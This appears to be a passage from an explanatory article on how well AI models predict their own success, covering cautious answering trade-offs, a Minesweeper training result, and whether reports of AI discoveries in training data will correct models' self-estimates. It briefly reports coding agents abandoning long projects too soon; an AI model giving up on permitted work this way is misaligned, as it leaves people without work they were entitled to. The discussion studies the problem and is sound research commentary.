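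If the model answered every question at the least cautious level, it got about 21% right. On that assumption, at the most cautious level it answered about 27% of the questions and got two-thirds of those right, losing about 15% of the correct answers it got at the least cautious level. That may be a good trade on an exam that penalizes mistakes, but a poor one in research, where a single success can be worth many failures.

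Training a model to be cautious does not necessarily make it less successful. In Minesweeper, a model trained with a reward for stopping safely won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6%, while a model trained only to win won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17%. Arora and colleagues suggest that the cautious model learned to reach safer positions, from which winning was easier. They did not test coding agents on long projects, the kind of work that models have abandoned too soon, so it is unclear whether the method would help there.

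### Will newer training data fix the problem?

Goedecke expects models to become less pessimistic about their abilities as reports of AI discoveries enter their training data. This seems plausible for famous open problems, because breakthroughs on them attract attention, but less likely for ordinary skills. Few people will write articles announcing that AI can now count letters, and many older articles about its failure to do so will stay online.

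Even favorable reports describe earlier models, so they will understate what newer models can do as long as abilities keep rising. Reports are also selective. GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 Erdős problems, but a model that learns only about those two could estimate its own chances as much higher than that. Many discoveries also took a lot of computing time or an expert's guidance, and a model that learns only about the result may predict that it can repeat it in ten minutes without help.

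Reports of success could mislead weaker models most. Suppose a strong model can solve 60% of a set of problems and a weak one 10%, and both predict that they will solve 30% because they learned from the same text. If new reports about the strong model then lead both to predict 60%, the strong model's error falls from 30 percentage points to zero. The weak model's error rises from 20 points to 50, so their average error stays at 25.

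Training on recent reports of AI discoveries could raise a weak model's predictions of its own success as much as a strong model's. This is plausible because a strong and a weak model sometimes give themselves the same chance of success, as GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B did on one terminal task. Researchers could test this by training a large and a small model on the same data, with and without the reports. If the reports raise both models' predictions by about the same amount, each model will still need evidence about its own performance to predict its success accurately.
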